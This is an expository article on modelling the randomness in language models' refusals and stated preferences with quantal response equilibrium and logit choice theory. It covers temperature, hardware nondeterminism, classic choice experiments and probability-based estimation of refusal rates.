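# Quantal Response Equilibrium as a Model of Sampling Noise in Language Models' Stated Preferences and Refusal Thresholds

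## Noisy choices in people and in language models

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced quantal response equilibrium in 1995 as a theory of how people play games when they sometimes make mistakes. Players choose better actions more often than worse ones, but not always, and each player takes the other players' mistakes into account. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also chooses with some randomness. It writes by drawing one word or piece of a word at a time, and the formula for the odds of each draw has the same form as the one economists most often use in the theory. This similarity suggests that the theory could help researchers separate a model's preferences from the randomness of the draws.

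Suppose a user sends a model the same borderline request, word for word, in twenty new conversations, and the model refuses eleven times and helps nine. What is its real answer? Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, found something similar after sending 876 harmful requests to four fairly small models, twenty times each, at four settings of randomness. One request, for a copyrighted passage, drew ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full ones.

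### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is fixed and usually holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Given the text so far, the model computes a number for every token in the vocabulary. This number is the token score (engineers call it a logit). Scores can be negative, and they need not add up to anything in particular, so a function called the softmax turns them into probabilities:

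$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The temperature $T$ is a setting that divides every score before the softmax. The program then draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a toy customer-service system with four possible next tokens: look up the order (score 2.5), escalate the case (1.35), ask a question (1.0), or deny the request (−1.0). At a temperature of 0.5, the system looks up the order 87% of the time and denies the request 0.1% of the time. These figures are 64% and 2% at a temperature of 1, and 45% and 8% at 2. Raising the temperature leaves the scores unchanged but spreads probability more evenly across the tokens.

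A temperature of exactly zero would require dividing by zero, so software that offers this setting usually switches to greedy decoding, which takes the highest-scoring token at every step and draws no random numbers. Even ordinary sampling is random only in a limited sense, because an algorithm generates the random numbers, and the same starting value (the seed) produces the same sequence.

Suppose the answer to the borderline request depends entirely on its first token, which is either "Sorry", with a score of 2.0, or "Sure", with a score of 1.8. At a temperature of 1, the probability of "Sorry" is $e^{2.0}/(e^{2.0}+e^{1.8})$, or 55%. It is 52% at a temperature of 2, 60% at 0.5 and 88% at 0.1, and greedy decoding always gives "Sorry".

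Only the gap between the two scores matters here. Scores of 102.0 and 101.8 would give the same probabilities. The natural way to express this is in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of one outcome divided by the probability of the other. A probability of 50% corresponds to log-odds of 0, 73% to log-odds of 1, and 88% to log-odds of 2. For two tokens the softmax formula becomes

$$\log\frac{p_1}{p_2} = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{T}$$

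so the log-odds of "Sorry" are 0.2 at a temperature of 1 and 0.4 at a temperature of 0.5.

A real refusal is a whole text that can begin in many ways, so the chance of a refusal is the combined chance of every text that counts as one. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ possible texts of twenty tokens, so nobody can add up these chances directly. Researchers therefore mostly estimate the chance of a refusal by sending the request many times and counting the refusals, as the imaginary user did.

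### Noisy choice before language models

Psychologists met the same problem in people. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone began from the fact that a person who compares the same two weights, shades of grey or samples of children's handwriting on different occasions does not always give the same verdict. In the case of handwriting, Thurstone supposed that each sample gives the observer an impression of its quality, and that this impression fluctuates between occasions around a most common value. The observer picks whichever sample makes the better impression at that moment. Thurstone wanted to measure the distance between the two samples' most common values.

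The frequencies of the verdicts are enough to recover this distance, given some assumptions about how the impressions fluctuate. In the simplest version of the law, the impressions of the samples are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves) with the same spread. If an observer prefers the first sample in 76 comparisons out of 100, the two samples are one unit apart, where the unit is that spread. The measurement depends on the noise, because if the observer preferred the first sample every time, nobody could tell from the verdicts how much better it was.

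Thurstone thought the spread could vary. He noted that an ambiguous sample produces more widely varying impressions than a clear one. The simplest version of his model assumes a constant spread, and he recommended it only for rough measurement.

In 1959 Duncan Luce, another psychologist, reached a very similar place without supposing anything about impressions. Luce's choice axiom is a condition on the choices themselves: the odds of choosing one option over another should not depend on which other options are available. It follows that each option has a positive number $v_i$ attached to it, and that the chance of choosing an option is its share of the total:

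$$P(i) = \frac{v_i}{\sum_j v_j}$$

If $v_i$ is written as $e^{u_i}$, this is the softmax formula with a temperature of 1. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, explain why economists prefer the exponential form. Money payoffs can be negative, which the plain ratio cannot handle, and adding the same amount to every payoff changes the plain ratio even though the decision is the same. The exponential form has neither problem. It can also include a number that sets how sharply choices respond to payoffs, which became the precision parameter of quantal response equilibrium.

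Economists also have a general name for Thurstone's idea, random utility. A chooser gives each option a fixed value $u_i$, a random disturbance $\varepsilon_i$ is added to it, and the chooser takes the option with the largest total. With normal disturbances this is Thurstone's theory. With disturbances from the double exponential distribution, a lopsided cousin of the bell curve, it gives exactly Luce's rule. Economists call the result the multinomial logit model, and Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, treat the two names as equivalent. (The word "logit" is an unlucky coincidence. In economics it names a model of choice probabilities, while in machine learning it usually means the raw score.)

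Yellott (1977), in *The Relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, showed how much choices can reveal about disturbances that are independent and all follow the same distribution. If people choose only between pairs, several distributions lead to Luce's rule, and no amount of data can distinguish them. Once the experiment includes choices among three options, only the double exponential leads to Luce's rule. A study that records only whether a model refused or helped is a study of pairs, so it cannot distinguish these distributions. In practice the difference is often small. For example, Luce's own table showed that the normal version and the ratio rule make almost identical predictions for pairs.

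Researchers agree less about what the disturbance stands for. Goeree and colleagues say it can represent limited rationality or variables the researcher cannot see, and that economists more commonly take the second view. Daniel McFadden, who made random utility a practical tool, described random utility in Access Magazine in terms of tastes that differ across a population. On that reading, each commuter may be quite sure about taking the bus or the car, and the probabilities describe the share of commuters who choose each.

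The theory's account of noise seems to fit a language model more cleanly than it fits people, because engineers add the model's randomness on purpose, know its formula and can switch it off, whereas the disturbance in people is a hypothesis. The theory's account of payoffs is less secure for a model. In a game experiment, the payoffs are sums of money that the experimenter chose. A model's token scores come from training, which adjusts them so that tokens that should be likely in a given context score high. The softmax formula does not make those scores a measure of how much the model values anything.

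### Why the answers differ

Researchers look for preferences in two sorts of answers, stated preferences and refusals. A stated preference is what a model says it would choose when asked, for instance, whether it would rather write a poem or correct a program. It may differ from what the model does when the choice has effects. The refusal threshold is the point on a graded scale of requests, say from harmless to very dangerous, at which the model refuses half the time. A request that the model refuses eleven times in twenty would lie very near this threshold.

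Both kinds of answers vary for several unrelated reasons. The most obvious is sampling noise, the variation that comes from drawing tokens at random, which is the only source that the temperature directly controls.

Wording is another source of variance. A researcher can ask about the poem and the program in either order, or call the options A and B or 1 and 2, without changing what the question means. If the answer changes as a result, that is wording variance. Greedy decoding does not remove it, since the greedy answers to two phrasings can differ. Larsen kept the wording of each request fixed, so wording cannot explain why the same request got different answers in that study. For the same reason, the study cannot show how many of the steady refusals would have remained refusals if the requests had been reworded.

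Someone also has to decide which answers count as refusals, and in large studies this judge is usually another language model. Larsen had two judges, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, sort answers into refusals, partial answers and full ones. On the models that both judged, they agreed 89.1% of the time. For each of 154 requests, Qwen 2.5 7B gave exactly the same text five times, and in nine of these cases the Claude judge gave the identical texts different labels. The rule for partial answers can matter more than these disagreements. The twenty answers for the copyrighted passage (ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full ones) give a refusal rate of 50% if partial answers count as help and 85% if they count as refusals.

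Hardware is the least expected source of noise. Computers round numbers, so the sum of a long list depends very slightly on the order of the additions, which can change with the number of requests a server processes together, called the batch size. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes the cause as numerical, not random. The last digits of the scores shift, and if the two best tokens are nearly tied, the winner can change. In an example from *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), greedy decoding completes a sentence with "eggs" on one run and "butter" on another. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test in which Qwen3-8B received one prompt in batches of different sizes, always with greedy decoding. The answer diverged from the original at the 58th token in a batch of eight, but did not diverge in batches of 32 and 128.

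These effects can be large. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy answers across twelve combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics contest had a standard deviation of up to 9% when the computer stored numbers in a common 16-bit format, but hardly varied with a more precise 32-bit format.

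Rounding errors affect borderline requests most. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran the same prompts fifty times in each configuration and recorded how far the token probabilities moved. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 moved noticeably, while those close to 0 or 1 barely moved. The underlying scores varied equally across the whole range, but the softmax curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. If rounding shifts the gap between the scores for "Sorry" and "Sure" by 0.05, a refusal probability of 55% changes by about 1.2 percentage points, and one of 99% by about 0.05 points. Fu and colleagues also point out that rounding can change which token is most likely, whereas changing the temperature cannot.

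### What a true preference could be

Whether a theory of noisy choice can remove the sampling noise and leave the preference depends on what "true preference" means. People who work on these questions mean at least three things by it.

It can mean a latent value, a quantity that underlies the answers but is obscured by the noise. This is Thurstone's view of handwriting. For the request that drew eleven refusals in twenty, the latent value would be the gap between the scores, which would stay at 0.2 whatever the temperature. The model would have a slight preference for refusing. But a habit of beginning answers with "Sorry", whatever the request, would also widen the gap, so the gap may reflect more than a preference.

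A model's preference can also mean its whole distribution of answers. On this view the model's real answer is "a refusal, 55% of the time", with no single underlying answer to uncover. The full title of *Stochastic CHAOS* even calls variability "the heartbeat" of artificial cognition. Chance still affects the estimate of the refusal rate, but only because twenty answers are a small sample. Eleven refusals in twenty are compatible with a true rate between about 34% and 74%, and sending the request more times would narrow that range. The rate also depends on the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5 the same model would refuse 60% of the time, and on this view it would have a different preference.

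Finally, it can mean the most likely answer, which here is a refusal. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) takes the refusal that greedy decoding produces as the reference and measures how often answers sampled at high temperatures depart from it. Larsen instead uses the majority label over all twenty answers. The two references can differ. Suppose an answer begins with "Sure" 40% of the time, "Sorry" 30% of the time and "Unfortunately" 30% of the time. Greedy decoding helps the user, although 60% of the sampled answers are refusals.

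Someone who wants the most likely answer can use greedy decoding or take a majority vote, and someone who wants the distribution can collect more answers. Neither needs a theory of choice to remove the sampling noise. Estimating the latent value does require one, because nobody can observe that value directly, and the estimated size depends on what the theory assumes about the noise.

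## How quantal response equilibrium works

In economics, a game is a situation in which a player's earnings depend on what other players do. The standard prediction for a game is its Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which every player makes the best reply to the others. Real players do not always make the best reply. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, kept the requirement that the players' strategies be replies to one another, but replaced the best reply with a noisy reply of the kind that Thurstone and Luce had studied.

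### From payoffs to choice probabilities

Goeree and colleagues introduce the theory with a small game about congestion. Two players each choose between two locations. Location 2 always pays 0.5. Location 1 pays $V - p$ on average, where $p$ is the probability that the other player goes there too. If $V$ is 1.2, a player earns 1.2 alone at location 1 and 0.2 when sharing it. Goeree and colleagues solve the game with Luce's plain ratio rule, but the example below uses the exponential (logit) form, which is more common in applied work.

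Quantal response equilibrium starts with expected payoffs. Suppose a player believes the other player will go to location 1 half the time. Location 1 then has an expected payoff of 0.7, which is 0.2 more than location 2. A player who made the best reply would always go to location 1.

McKelvey and Palfrey's player instead follows the random utility rule, with expected payoffs as the fixed values. If the expected payoffs are $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ and the disturbances are $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, the player goes to location 1 when

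$$\pi_1 + \frac{\varepsilon_1}{\lambda} > \pi_2 + \frac{\varepsilon_2}{\lambda}$$

The number $\lambda$ is the precision. As it increases, the disturbances shrink, and choices go from depending mostly on the disturbances to depending only on the payoffs.

Researchers can interpret the disturbances as errors or as tastes they cannot observe. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, point out that players need not make mistakes under the second interpretation. Each player knows their own disturbances but only the probability distribution of the other players' disturbances, and makes the best choice given this information. The choice probabilities are the same under both interpretations, so researchers cannot tell from a good fit to the data whether the random part of a choice is error or taste.

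The rule that turns expected payoffs into choice probabilities is the quantal response function. Double exponential disturbances (also called extreme-value disturbances) again lead to the logit formula, now with each payoff multiplied by the precision:

$$P(j) = \frac{e^{\lambda \pi_j}}{\sum_k e^{\lambda \pi_k}}$$

The exponentials come from a convenient property of the double exponential distribution, in which the chance that a disturbance is below $x$ is $\exp(-e^{-x})$. For each action $j$, define a number $t_j = e^{-(\lambda\pi_j + \varepsilon_j)}$. The action with the largest total has the smallest $t_j$, so the choice is a kind of race that the lowest number wins. A line of algebra gives

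$$\Pr(t_j > t) = \exp\left(-t\,e^{\lambda \pi_j}\right)$$

This is the formula for the waiting time until an event that occurs at a constant rate of $e^{\lambda\pi_j}$. With several independent events of this kind, the probability that a particular one happens first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the logit formula.

### What a response function must do

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey later showed that the theory does not need the disturbances. It only needs a regular response function, which is their term for one that meets four conditions. The player must give every action some chance (interiority). Small changes in payoffs must cause only small changes in the probabilities (continuity). If the payoff of one action rises while the others stay the same, the player must choose that action more often (responsiveness). The player must also choose a better-paying action more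 often than a worse-paying one, and two equally good actions equally often (monotonicity).

No set of observations could refute interiority or continuity, so only responsiveness and monotonicity can be tested against behaviour. The logit function meets all four conditions. Monotonicity also rules out response bias. A player who favours whichever option is listed first will choose it more than half the time when two options have equal payoffs, and the logit function cannot reproduce this at any value of $\lambda$.

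### Finding the fixed point

So far $p$ has been one player's belief about the other. A quantal response equilibrium is a set of probabilities in which these beliefs are correct. In the notation of Haile and colleagues, a set of probabilities $\pi$ is an equilibrium if, for every player $i$ and every action $j$,

$$\pi_{ij} = \sigma_{ij}\big(\bar u_i(\pi)\big)$$

where $\bar u_i(\pi)$ lists player $i$'s expected payoffs when the others play according to $\pi$, and $\sigma_{ij}$ is the quantal response function. Mathematicians call such a point a fixed point, because putting the probabilities through the right-hand side returns the same probabilities.

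In the congestion game the two players are in the same position, so it is natural to look for an equilibrium in which both go to location 1 with the same probability. The payoff difference between the locations is $(1.2 - p) - 0.5$, or $0.7 - p$, and the condition becomes

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda(0.7 - p)}}$$

The $p$ on the right is each player's belief, and the $p$ on the left is their response to it. The equation has no closed-form solution, but a spreadsheet is enough to solve it. The table lists some beliefs and the response to each.

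| Belief about the other player | Payoff advantage of location 1 | Response at λ = 2 | Response at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.599 | 0.881 |
| 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.574 | 0.818 |
| 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.565 | 0.786 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.550 | 0.731 |
| 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.525 | 0.622 |
| 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

At a precision of 2, the response is above the belief in the row for 0.55 and below it in the row for 0.57, so the equilibrium lies between them. A finer grid puts it at 0.566. At a precision of 10, the equilibrium is between 0.60 and 0.65, at about 0.642.

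The same reasoning proves that an equilibrium always exists in this game. The response is above the belief when the belief is 0 and below it when the belief is 1, so a continuous response curve must equal the belief somewhere in between. For larger games, McKelvey and Palfrey used a general fixed-point theorem to prove that an equilibrium exists.

Repeated substitution, which computes the response to a belief, then the response to that response, and so on, finds the equilibrium at a precision of 2. Starting from a belief of 0.5, the sequence runs 0.599, 0.550, 0.574, 0.563 and eventually settles at 0.566. At a precision of 10, it runs 0.5, 0.881, 0.141, 0.996, 0.049, and then alternates indefinitely between about 0.048 and 0.999. Bland and Turocy (2024), in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, warn that repeated substitution may fail to converge except at low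 precision. They recommend starting at a precision of zero, where the solution is obvious, and following the curve of equilibria from there.

The two numbers in the endless loop also form an equilibrium. If one player goes to location 1 with probability 0.999 and the other with probability 0.048, each is responding correctly to the other. A game can have several quantal response equilibria at the same precision.

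### From pure chance to Nash equilibrium

At a precision of zero, payoffs have no effect and players choose every action equally often, so $p$ is 0.5. As the precision rises, the symmetric equilibrium of the congestion game moves through 0.566 and 0.642 towards 0.7, the symmetric Nash equilibrium, where both locations have the same payoff. The payoff advantage shrinks as the precision grows, but the product of the two approaches 0.85, the log-odds of 70%. Players with almost no noise therefore settle near 70% rather than 50%, even though the payoffs there are almost equal.

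McKelvey and Palfrey proved that, in the logit version, equilibria always approach Nash equilibria as the noise vanishes, although they may not reach all of them. In almost every game, the path that starts from pure chance leads to one particular Nash equilibrium, so the theory also offers a way to choose among several. (The congestion game is an exception. Because of its perfect symmetry, the path branches at a precision of about 4.2.)

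The precision $\lambda$ depends on the unit of payoff. Restating payoffs in cents instead of dollars makes every payoff a hundred times larger, so $\lambda$ must be a hundred times smaller to give the same probabilities. Two estimates of $\lambda$ are comparable only if their payoffs are in the same unit.

Some of the theory's predictions do not depend on the logit formula. If the disturbances are independent and all follow the same distribution, each player's probability of choosing location 1 in the congestion game's symmetric equilibrium must lie between 0.5 and 0.7, whatever that distribution is. Above 0.7, location 1 would have the lower payoff, yet both players would choose it more than half the time, which the assumption rules out. Haile and colleagues proved that without this assumption about the disturbances, the theory can match any behaviour in a single game.

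### What the 1995 paper fitted

McKelvey and Palfrey tested the theory on data from other researchers' laboratory experiments, and chose for each data set the precision that made the observed choices most likely. In one of the games, which came from Jack Ochs, the row player chooses top or bottom and the column player chooses left or right. The row player earns 4 units at top-left and 1 unit at bottom-right, while the column player earns 1 unit at top-right and 1 unit at bottom-left.

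In the Nash equilibrium, the row player chooses top half the time and the column player chooses left a fifth of the time. The row player doesn't favor top, even though it can pay four times as much as bottom, because each player mixes in the proportions that leave the *other* player indifferent. The 4 therefore affects only the column player's choices. Most people in the row player's position are drawn to the larger payoff. Quantal response equilibrium allows for this by having the row player choose top more than half the time at every finite precision above zero.

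Bland and Turocy repeated the 1995 estimates and got the same results:

| Periods | Top, observed | Top, fitted | Left, observed | Left, fitted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 52.7% | 61.5% | 36.6% | 38.3% | 1.86 |
| 17–32 | 57.3% | 61.0% | 39.3% | 40.5% | 1.57 |
| 33–48 | 61.0% | 61.4% | 30.2% | 30.1% | 3.31 |
| 49–52 | 45.5% | 50.0% | 28.5% | 20.0% | infinite |

Nash equilibrium predicts 50% and 20% in every row. In periods 33 to 48, quantal response equilibrium is accurate to within half a percentage point, while Nash equilibrium is off by about ten points for both players. In the first sixteen periods, quantal response equilibrium fits less well and overstates how often the row player chooses top by nearly nine points. Precision falls in the second block and then doubles in the third, so it does not rise steadily with experience.

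In the last block, the estimated precision was infinite, which suggests that the players had learned to play the Nash equilibrium, but both players mostly chose the worse option. The row player chose top only 45.5% of the time, although top was the better choice. This made left better for the column player, who chose right 71.5% of the time. Bland and Turocy estimated the precision again with a popular shortcut, which takes the observed frequencies as the players' beliefs and fits the logit formula to the resulting payoffs. The shortcut gave precisions of 1.01, 1.52 and 3.34 for the three earlier blocks and zero, meaning purely random choice, for the last. The two methods disagreed because the last block's frequencies were close to the Nash equilibrium but on the wrong side of it.

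Even when the theory is true, precision is hard to estimate from a small sample. Turocy (2016), in *Doing statistical game theory*, ran 100 simulations of the Ochs game, each with 50 plays and a true precision of 1.5. The estimates averaged 1.50 but ranged from 0 to 5.2. Turocy also could not reproduce the 1995 paper's figure for the overall likelihood of the data in the first block, although the fitted precision and probabilities agreed closely.

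Precision also varies between experiments. Turocy gives the 1995 estimates for two other games, with payoffs converted to the same currency, as about 1.3 for an experiment by Barry O'Neill and about 0.25 for one by Amnon Rapoport and Richard Boebel. The games had different numbers of actions and different players, so the values need not be identical, but a fivefold difference means that people's $\lambda$ is not fixed across games.

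The same precision sometimes fits several games well. Goeree and colleagues use a precision of 0.4 for two experiments by Russell Cooper and co-workers. One was a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, though both would earn more if both cooperated. Nash equilibrium predicts no cooperation, the logit equilibrium predicts about 22%, and the players cooperated in 20–25% of the later rounds. The other game rewarded players for choosing different actions, but both preferred the same one. Nash equilibrium predicts that they choose the less attractive action 25% of the time, the logit equilibrium predicts about 40%, and the players chose it 37% of the time.

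The prisoner's dilemma is weaker evidence than the second game, because the model can fit any cooperation rate below one half by adjusting the precision. In the second game, the equilibrium has to lie between 25% and 50%. Goeree and colleagues warn that a precision that fits one experiment may not fit another.

Other results are less favourable. Haile and colleagues report that McKelvey, Palfrey and Roberto Weber found in 2000 that the logit version failed to fit a set of asymmetric games when both players had to share one precision value, and proposed giving each player a separate one. The theory also predicts that people choose more precisely when the experimenter multiplies all the payoffs, but the effect in experiments often differs in size from the prediction.

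### Testing choices and beliefs separately

A fit to choice frequencies jointly tests the assumptions that players respond sensibly to their beliefs and that those beliefs are correct. Evan Friedman and Jeremy Ward separated the two assumptions in an experiment by asking people what they believed.

Their main treatment had 110 students, who played six games very similar to the Ochs game. The row player's payoff at top-left varied from 1 to 80, while the other winning payoffs stayed at 20. Each point was worth a one-percentage-point chance of winning \$10. In the second half of the experiment, the students played each game five times. Each time, they stated how likely they thought their opponent was to choose a certain action, then chose their own. They saw no results until the end, so they could not learn from experience.

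In *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, Friedman and Ward (2019) reported systematic violations of the theory's assumptions. Responsiveness held, but monotonicity failed for row players, and beliefs were biased. In a 2024 revision of the paper, they reject only the assumption that beliefs are correct.

Friedman and Ward changed their verdict on monotonicity between the 2019 version of their paper and the revision. In the game with a payoff of 80, top is the better choice for any row player who thinks the opponent will choose left more than 20% of the time. In the data, row players chose top more than half the time only when they put that chance above about 35%. The 2019 version counted this as a violation, but suggested that players may value 80 points at less than four times as much as 20 points. The revision uses a single parameter, fitted to all six games, to account for this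 difference in value. This removes the violations, and Friedman and Ward conclude that monotonicity survives. The adjustment is reasonable, but it preserves the choice rule by changing the payoffs. An experimenter who pays in money can at least check whether that change is plausible.

The data supported responsiveness in both versions. A one-point change in a column player's belief went with a change of 0.4 to 1 point in the probability of choosing an action. This was true even when the belief was so far from indifference that the better action was obvious.

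The failure of the assumption that players have correct beliefs is harder to fix. Row players chose top roughly half the time in all six games. Column players expected them to choose it overwhelmingly when it could pay 80, and hardly ever when it could pay only 1 or 2. They were right about the direction of the payoff's effect but greatly exaggerated its size. Row players' beliefs about column players were close to the truth, so the error was limited to the column players, who made up half the people in the experiment.

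The beliefs were also noisy. When the same person faced the same game five times, their highest and lowest stated beliefs differed by 23 percentage points on average. Those swings predicted what the person then chose, so they were not just reporting errors. Friedman and Ward found that they could predict each person's choices about equally well assuming only noisy beliefs or only noisy actions. The latest version of their paper (Friedman and Ward, 2025) reaches the same conclusion.

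Researchers cannot tell from choices alone whether the noise is in how players choose or in what they believe. Friedman (2022), in *Stochastic Equilibria*, developed a rival theory in which players always make the best reply but their beliefs fluctuate. In games like Ochs's, the two theories allow exactly the same sets of choice frequencies. A researcher who fits quantal response equilibrium to such data will attribute all the noise to choosing. In an invented example from Friedman and Ward, players choose the better action 60% of the time in a game where they must guess what the opponent will do. The researcher then removes the guessing by fixing each action's payoff at the average it earned in the game. The fitted model still predicts 60%, but people who can see which action pays more might well choose it 95% of the time.

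### One chooser

Fixing the payoffs also removes the equilibrium. Suppose that the second player in the congestion game is a machine that goes to location 1 exactly half the time, and that the first player knows this. Location 1 pays 0.7 and location 2 pays 0.5, whatever the first player does. At a precision of 2, the probability of going to location 1 is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2(0.7 - 0.5)}} = 0.599$$

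In an individual decision, the unknown probability appears only on the left side of the equation, so the equation gives it directly. No belief about another player has to match that player's behavior, and each precision gives exactly one answer. The model reduces to the quantal response function, whose logit form is the multinomial logit model. Goeree and colleagues call an individual decision "a trivial special case of a game". The shortcut for estimating precision uses the same reduction by holding the payoffs at their observed values and treating each player as a separate chooser.

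Most of the preference questions that researchers ask language models are of this kind. If a researcher asks a model whether it would rather write a poem or correct a program, the value of the poem does not depend on how often some other player would choose poems. A study that analyses the answers with the logit formula is using Luce's and Thurstone's theory of individual choice and does not use McKelvey and Palfrey's contribution. Laboratory experiments on responsiveness and monotonicity are still relevant to such a study because they bear on the formula, but success in predicting how two players respond to each other is not.

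Refusals are usually individual decisions too. A model may not know whether the person asking about a poison is a novelist or a poisoner, but this is still an individual decision if the chances are fixed, because they can be included in the expected payoff of helping. The decision becomes a game when users react to the model's behavior. If people with bad intentions disguise their requests because the model refuses plain ones, the value of answering an innocent-looking request depends on how often the model refuses, so the model's refusal rate and the users' disguises have to be worked out together.

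The equilibrium is also needed when a model's payoff depends on what another copy of the model chooses. For example, two copies might each choose between two servers, where the first is faster unless both use it. If the payoffs are those of the congestion game, each copy's best choice depends on the other's probabilities, so the equilibrium is again a fixed point.

The difference is greatest when the noise disappears. Against the machine that goes to location 1 half the time, a player whose precision rises without limit ends up going there every time, which shows that location 1 is worth more. When both players' precision rises together, the symmetric equilibrium approaches 70%, the rate at which the two locations are equally good. The 70% does not measure how strongly either player prefers location 1.

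## When sampling temperature behaves like the noise in the theory

A language model that must answer with a single token makes an individual decision. The softmax divides each token score by the temperature $T$, and the logit formula multiplies each payoff by the precision, so if token scores are treated as payoffs, the precision is $1/T$. In a random utility model, the temperature sets the size of the noise added to each score.

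### One token and two answers

Suppose a researcher writes a series of requests about household chemicals, grades them by severity $s$, and has the model answer each one with a single token, either "refuse" or "comply". Suppose also that the gap between the two scores grows steadily with severity and is zero at severity $\tau$:

$$z_{\text{refuse}} - z_{\text{comply}} = \beta(s - \tau)$$

Here $\beta$ is the amount by which the gap grows with each step of severity. The log-odds of a refusal are this gap divided by the temperature. Converting log-odds into a probability gives

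$$P(\text{refuse}) = \sigma\left(\frac{\beta(s-\tau)}{T}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. At severity $\tau$ the gap is zero, and zero divided by any temperature is still zero. The model therefore refuses half the time there at every temperature, which makes $\tau$ the refusal threshold. The slope is $\beta/T$, so halving the temperature doubles it. With $\beta = 1.2$ and $\tau = 4$, the refusal rates are:

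| Severity | Score gap | T = 2 | T = 1 | T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2.4 | 23% | 8% | 1% |
| 3 | −1.2 | 35% | 23% | 8% |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 65% | 77% | 92% |
| 6 | 2.4 | 77% | 92% | 99% |

The threshold would stay in place even if the gap grew unevenly. As long as the gap crosses zero only once, the refusal rate is 50% at that point and nowhere else. Steady growth matters for the slope because it lets one number describe the whole curve.

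The researcher knows the temperature and can remove its effect by multiplying the log-odds by $T$, which gives the score gap. A refusal rate of 65% at a temperature of 2 corresponds to log-odds of 0.6, and a rate of 92% at 0.5 corresponds to log-odds of 2.4, so both give a gap of 1.2. The same correction works for slopes. Two laboratories that tested this model at temperatures of 2 and 0.5 would report slopes of 0.6 and 2.4, but both slopes become 1.2 when multiplied by the temperature. If the corrected slopes still differed, that would be evidence against the formula.

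At a temperature of zero, the curve becomes a step. Greedy decoding gives "comply" for everything below severity 4 and "refuse" for everything above it, so a researcher can find the threshold from where the answer changes. The greedy answers don't show how steep the slope is, though, because they would be the same whether $\beta$ were 0.1 or 10.

In practice the model will sometimes produce a third token, such as "It". This does not change the ratio between the other two, so the researcher can drop the stray answers and calculate the share of refusals among the rest. Counting the stray answers as compliance would incorrectly put the share of refusals at severity 4 below half, by an amount that depends on the temperature.

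### Probabilities in place of repeated sampling

Estimating a refusal rate by sampling takes many answers. If the true rate is 77%, an estimate from 100 answers has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. But the software that runs a model calculates the probability of each possible next token before drawing one, and much of this software can report those probabilities. If the answer is a single token, one query gives the 77% directly.

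Sun and Zhang (2026), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, extended this idea to answers in whole sentences. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o which of two brands of diapers it would buy, Pampers or Huggies, or whether it would buy neither. Some answers began "I would choose" and others "Based on the information provided", so the brand name appeared at different places, on average around the sixth token. Sun and Zhang look for the first token that settles the choice, which they call the pivot token. For each option $j$ they then calculate

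$$b(j) = \frac{P(j)}{\sum_k P(k)}$$

where $P(j)$ is the probability of that option's token at the pivot position and the sum covers all the options. They call $b$ the "model belief", but use the term only as a label and take no position on whether language models have beliefs.

Their main result is that the average of $b$ over many runs equals the share of runs in which the model chooses the option. Among runs with the same text up to the pivot token, the model chooses Pampers with probability $b(\text{Pampers})$, because the program draws that token with that probability. Averaging over every possible text before the pivot token, weighted by how often it occurs, gives the overall chance of choosing Pampers. The proof requires the program to draw tokens in proportion to the probabilities it reports, which means a temperature of 1 and no tokens excluded from the draw.

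Model belief is also less noisy than the choices. If a researcher records each choice of Pampers as 1 and any other choice as 0, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{choice}) = \mathrm{Var}(b) + \mathrm{E}[b(1-b)]$$

The variance of $b$ comes from differences in the text before the pivot token, and $\mathrm{E}[b(1-b)]$ comes from drawing the pivot token. Recording the probability removes the noise of that draw. In the diaper study, the variance averaged 0.1109 for choices and 0.0046 for model belief, so the draw accounted for about 96% of the variance in choices.

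Sun and Zhang kept the price of Huggies at 30 cents, varied the price of Pampers from 25 to 40 cents, and ran each of the 16 prompts 1,000 times. They fitted a multinomial logit model in which a price coefficient serves as $\beta$. They needed 93 runs per price using choices, but only 5 using model belief, to come within 10% of the full-data coefficient with 95% confidence. Coming within 5% took 383 and 16 runs. Model belief thus needed about 20 times fewer runs, though only about 6 times fewer with the newer GPT-5.2. The advantage also shrinks as data accumulate, and with 100 runs per price the two methods gave practically the same coefficient.

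The diaper data do not fit the formula exactly. The share of Pampers fell to about half at 34 cents, which corresponds to a refusal threshold, but rose again slightly at 35 and 40 cents. Sun and Zhang suggest that round numbers may have a special effect because they are more common in text. A logit curve with one slope cannot reproduce such bumps, however precisely a researcher measures each probability.

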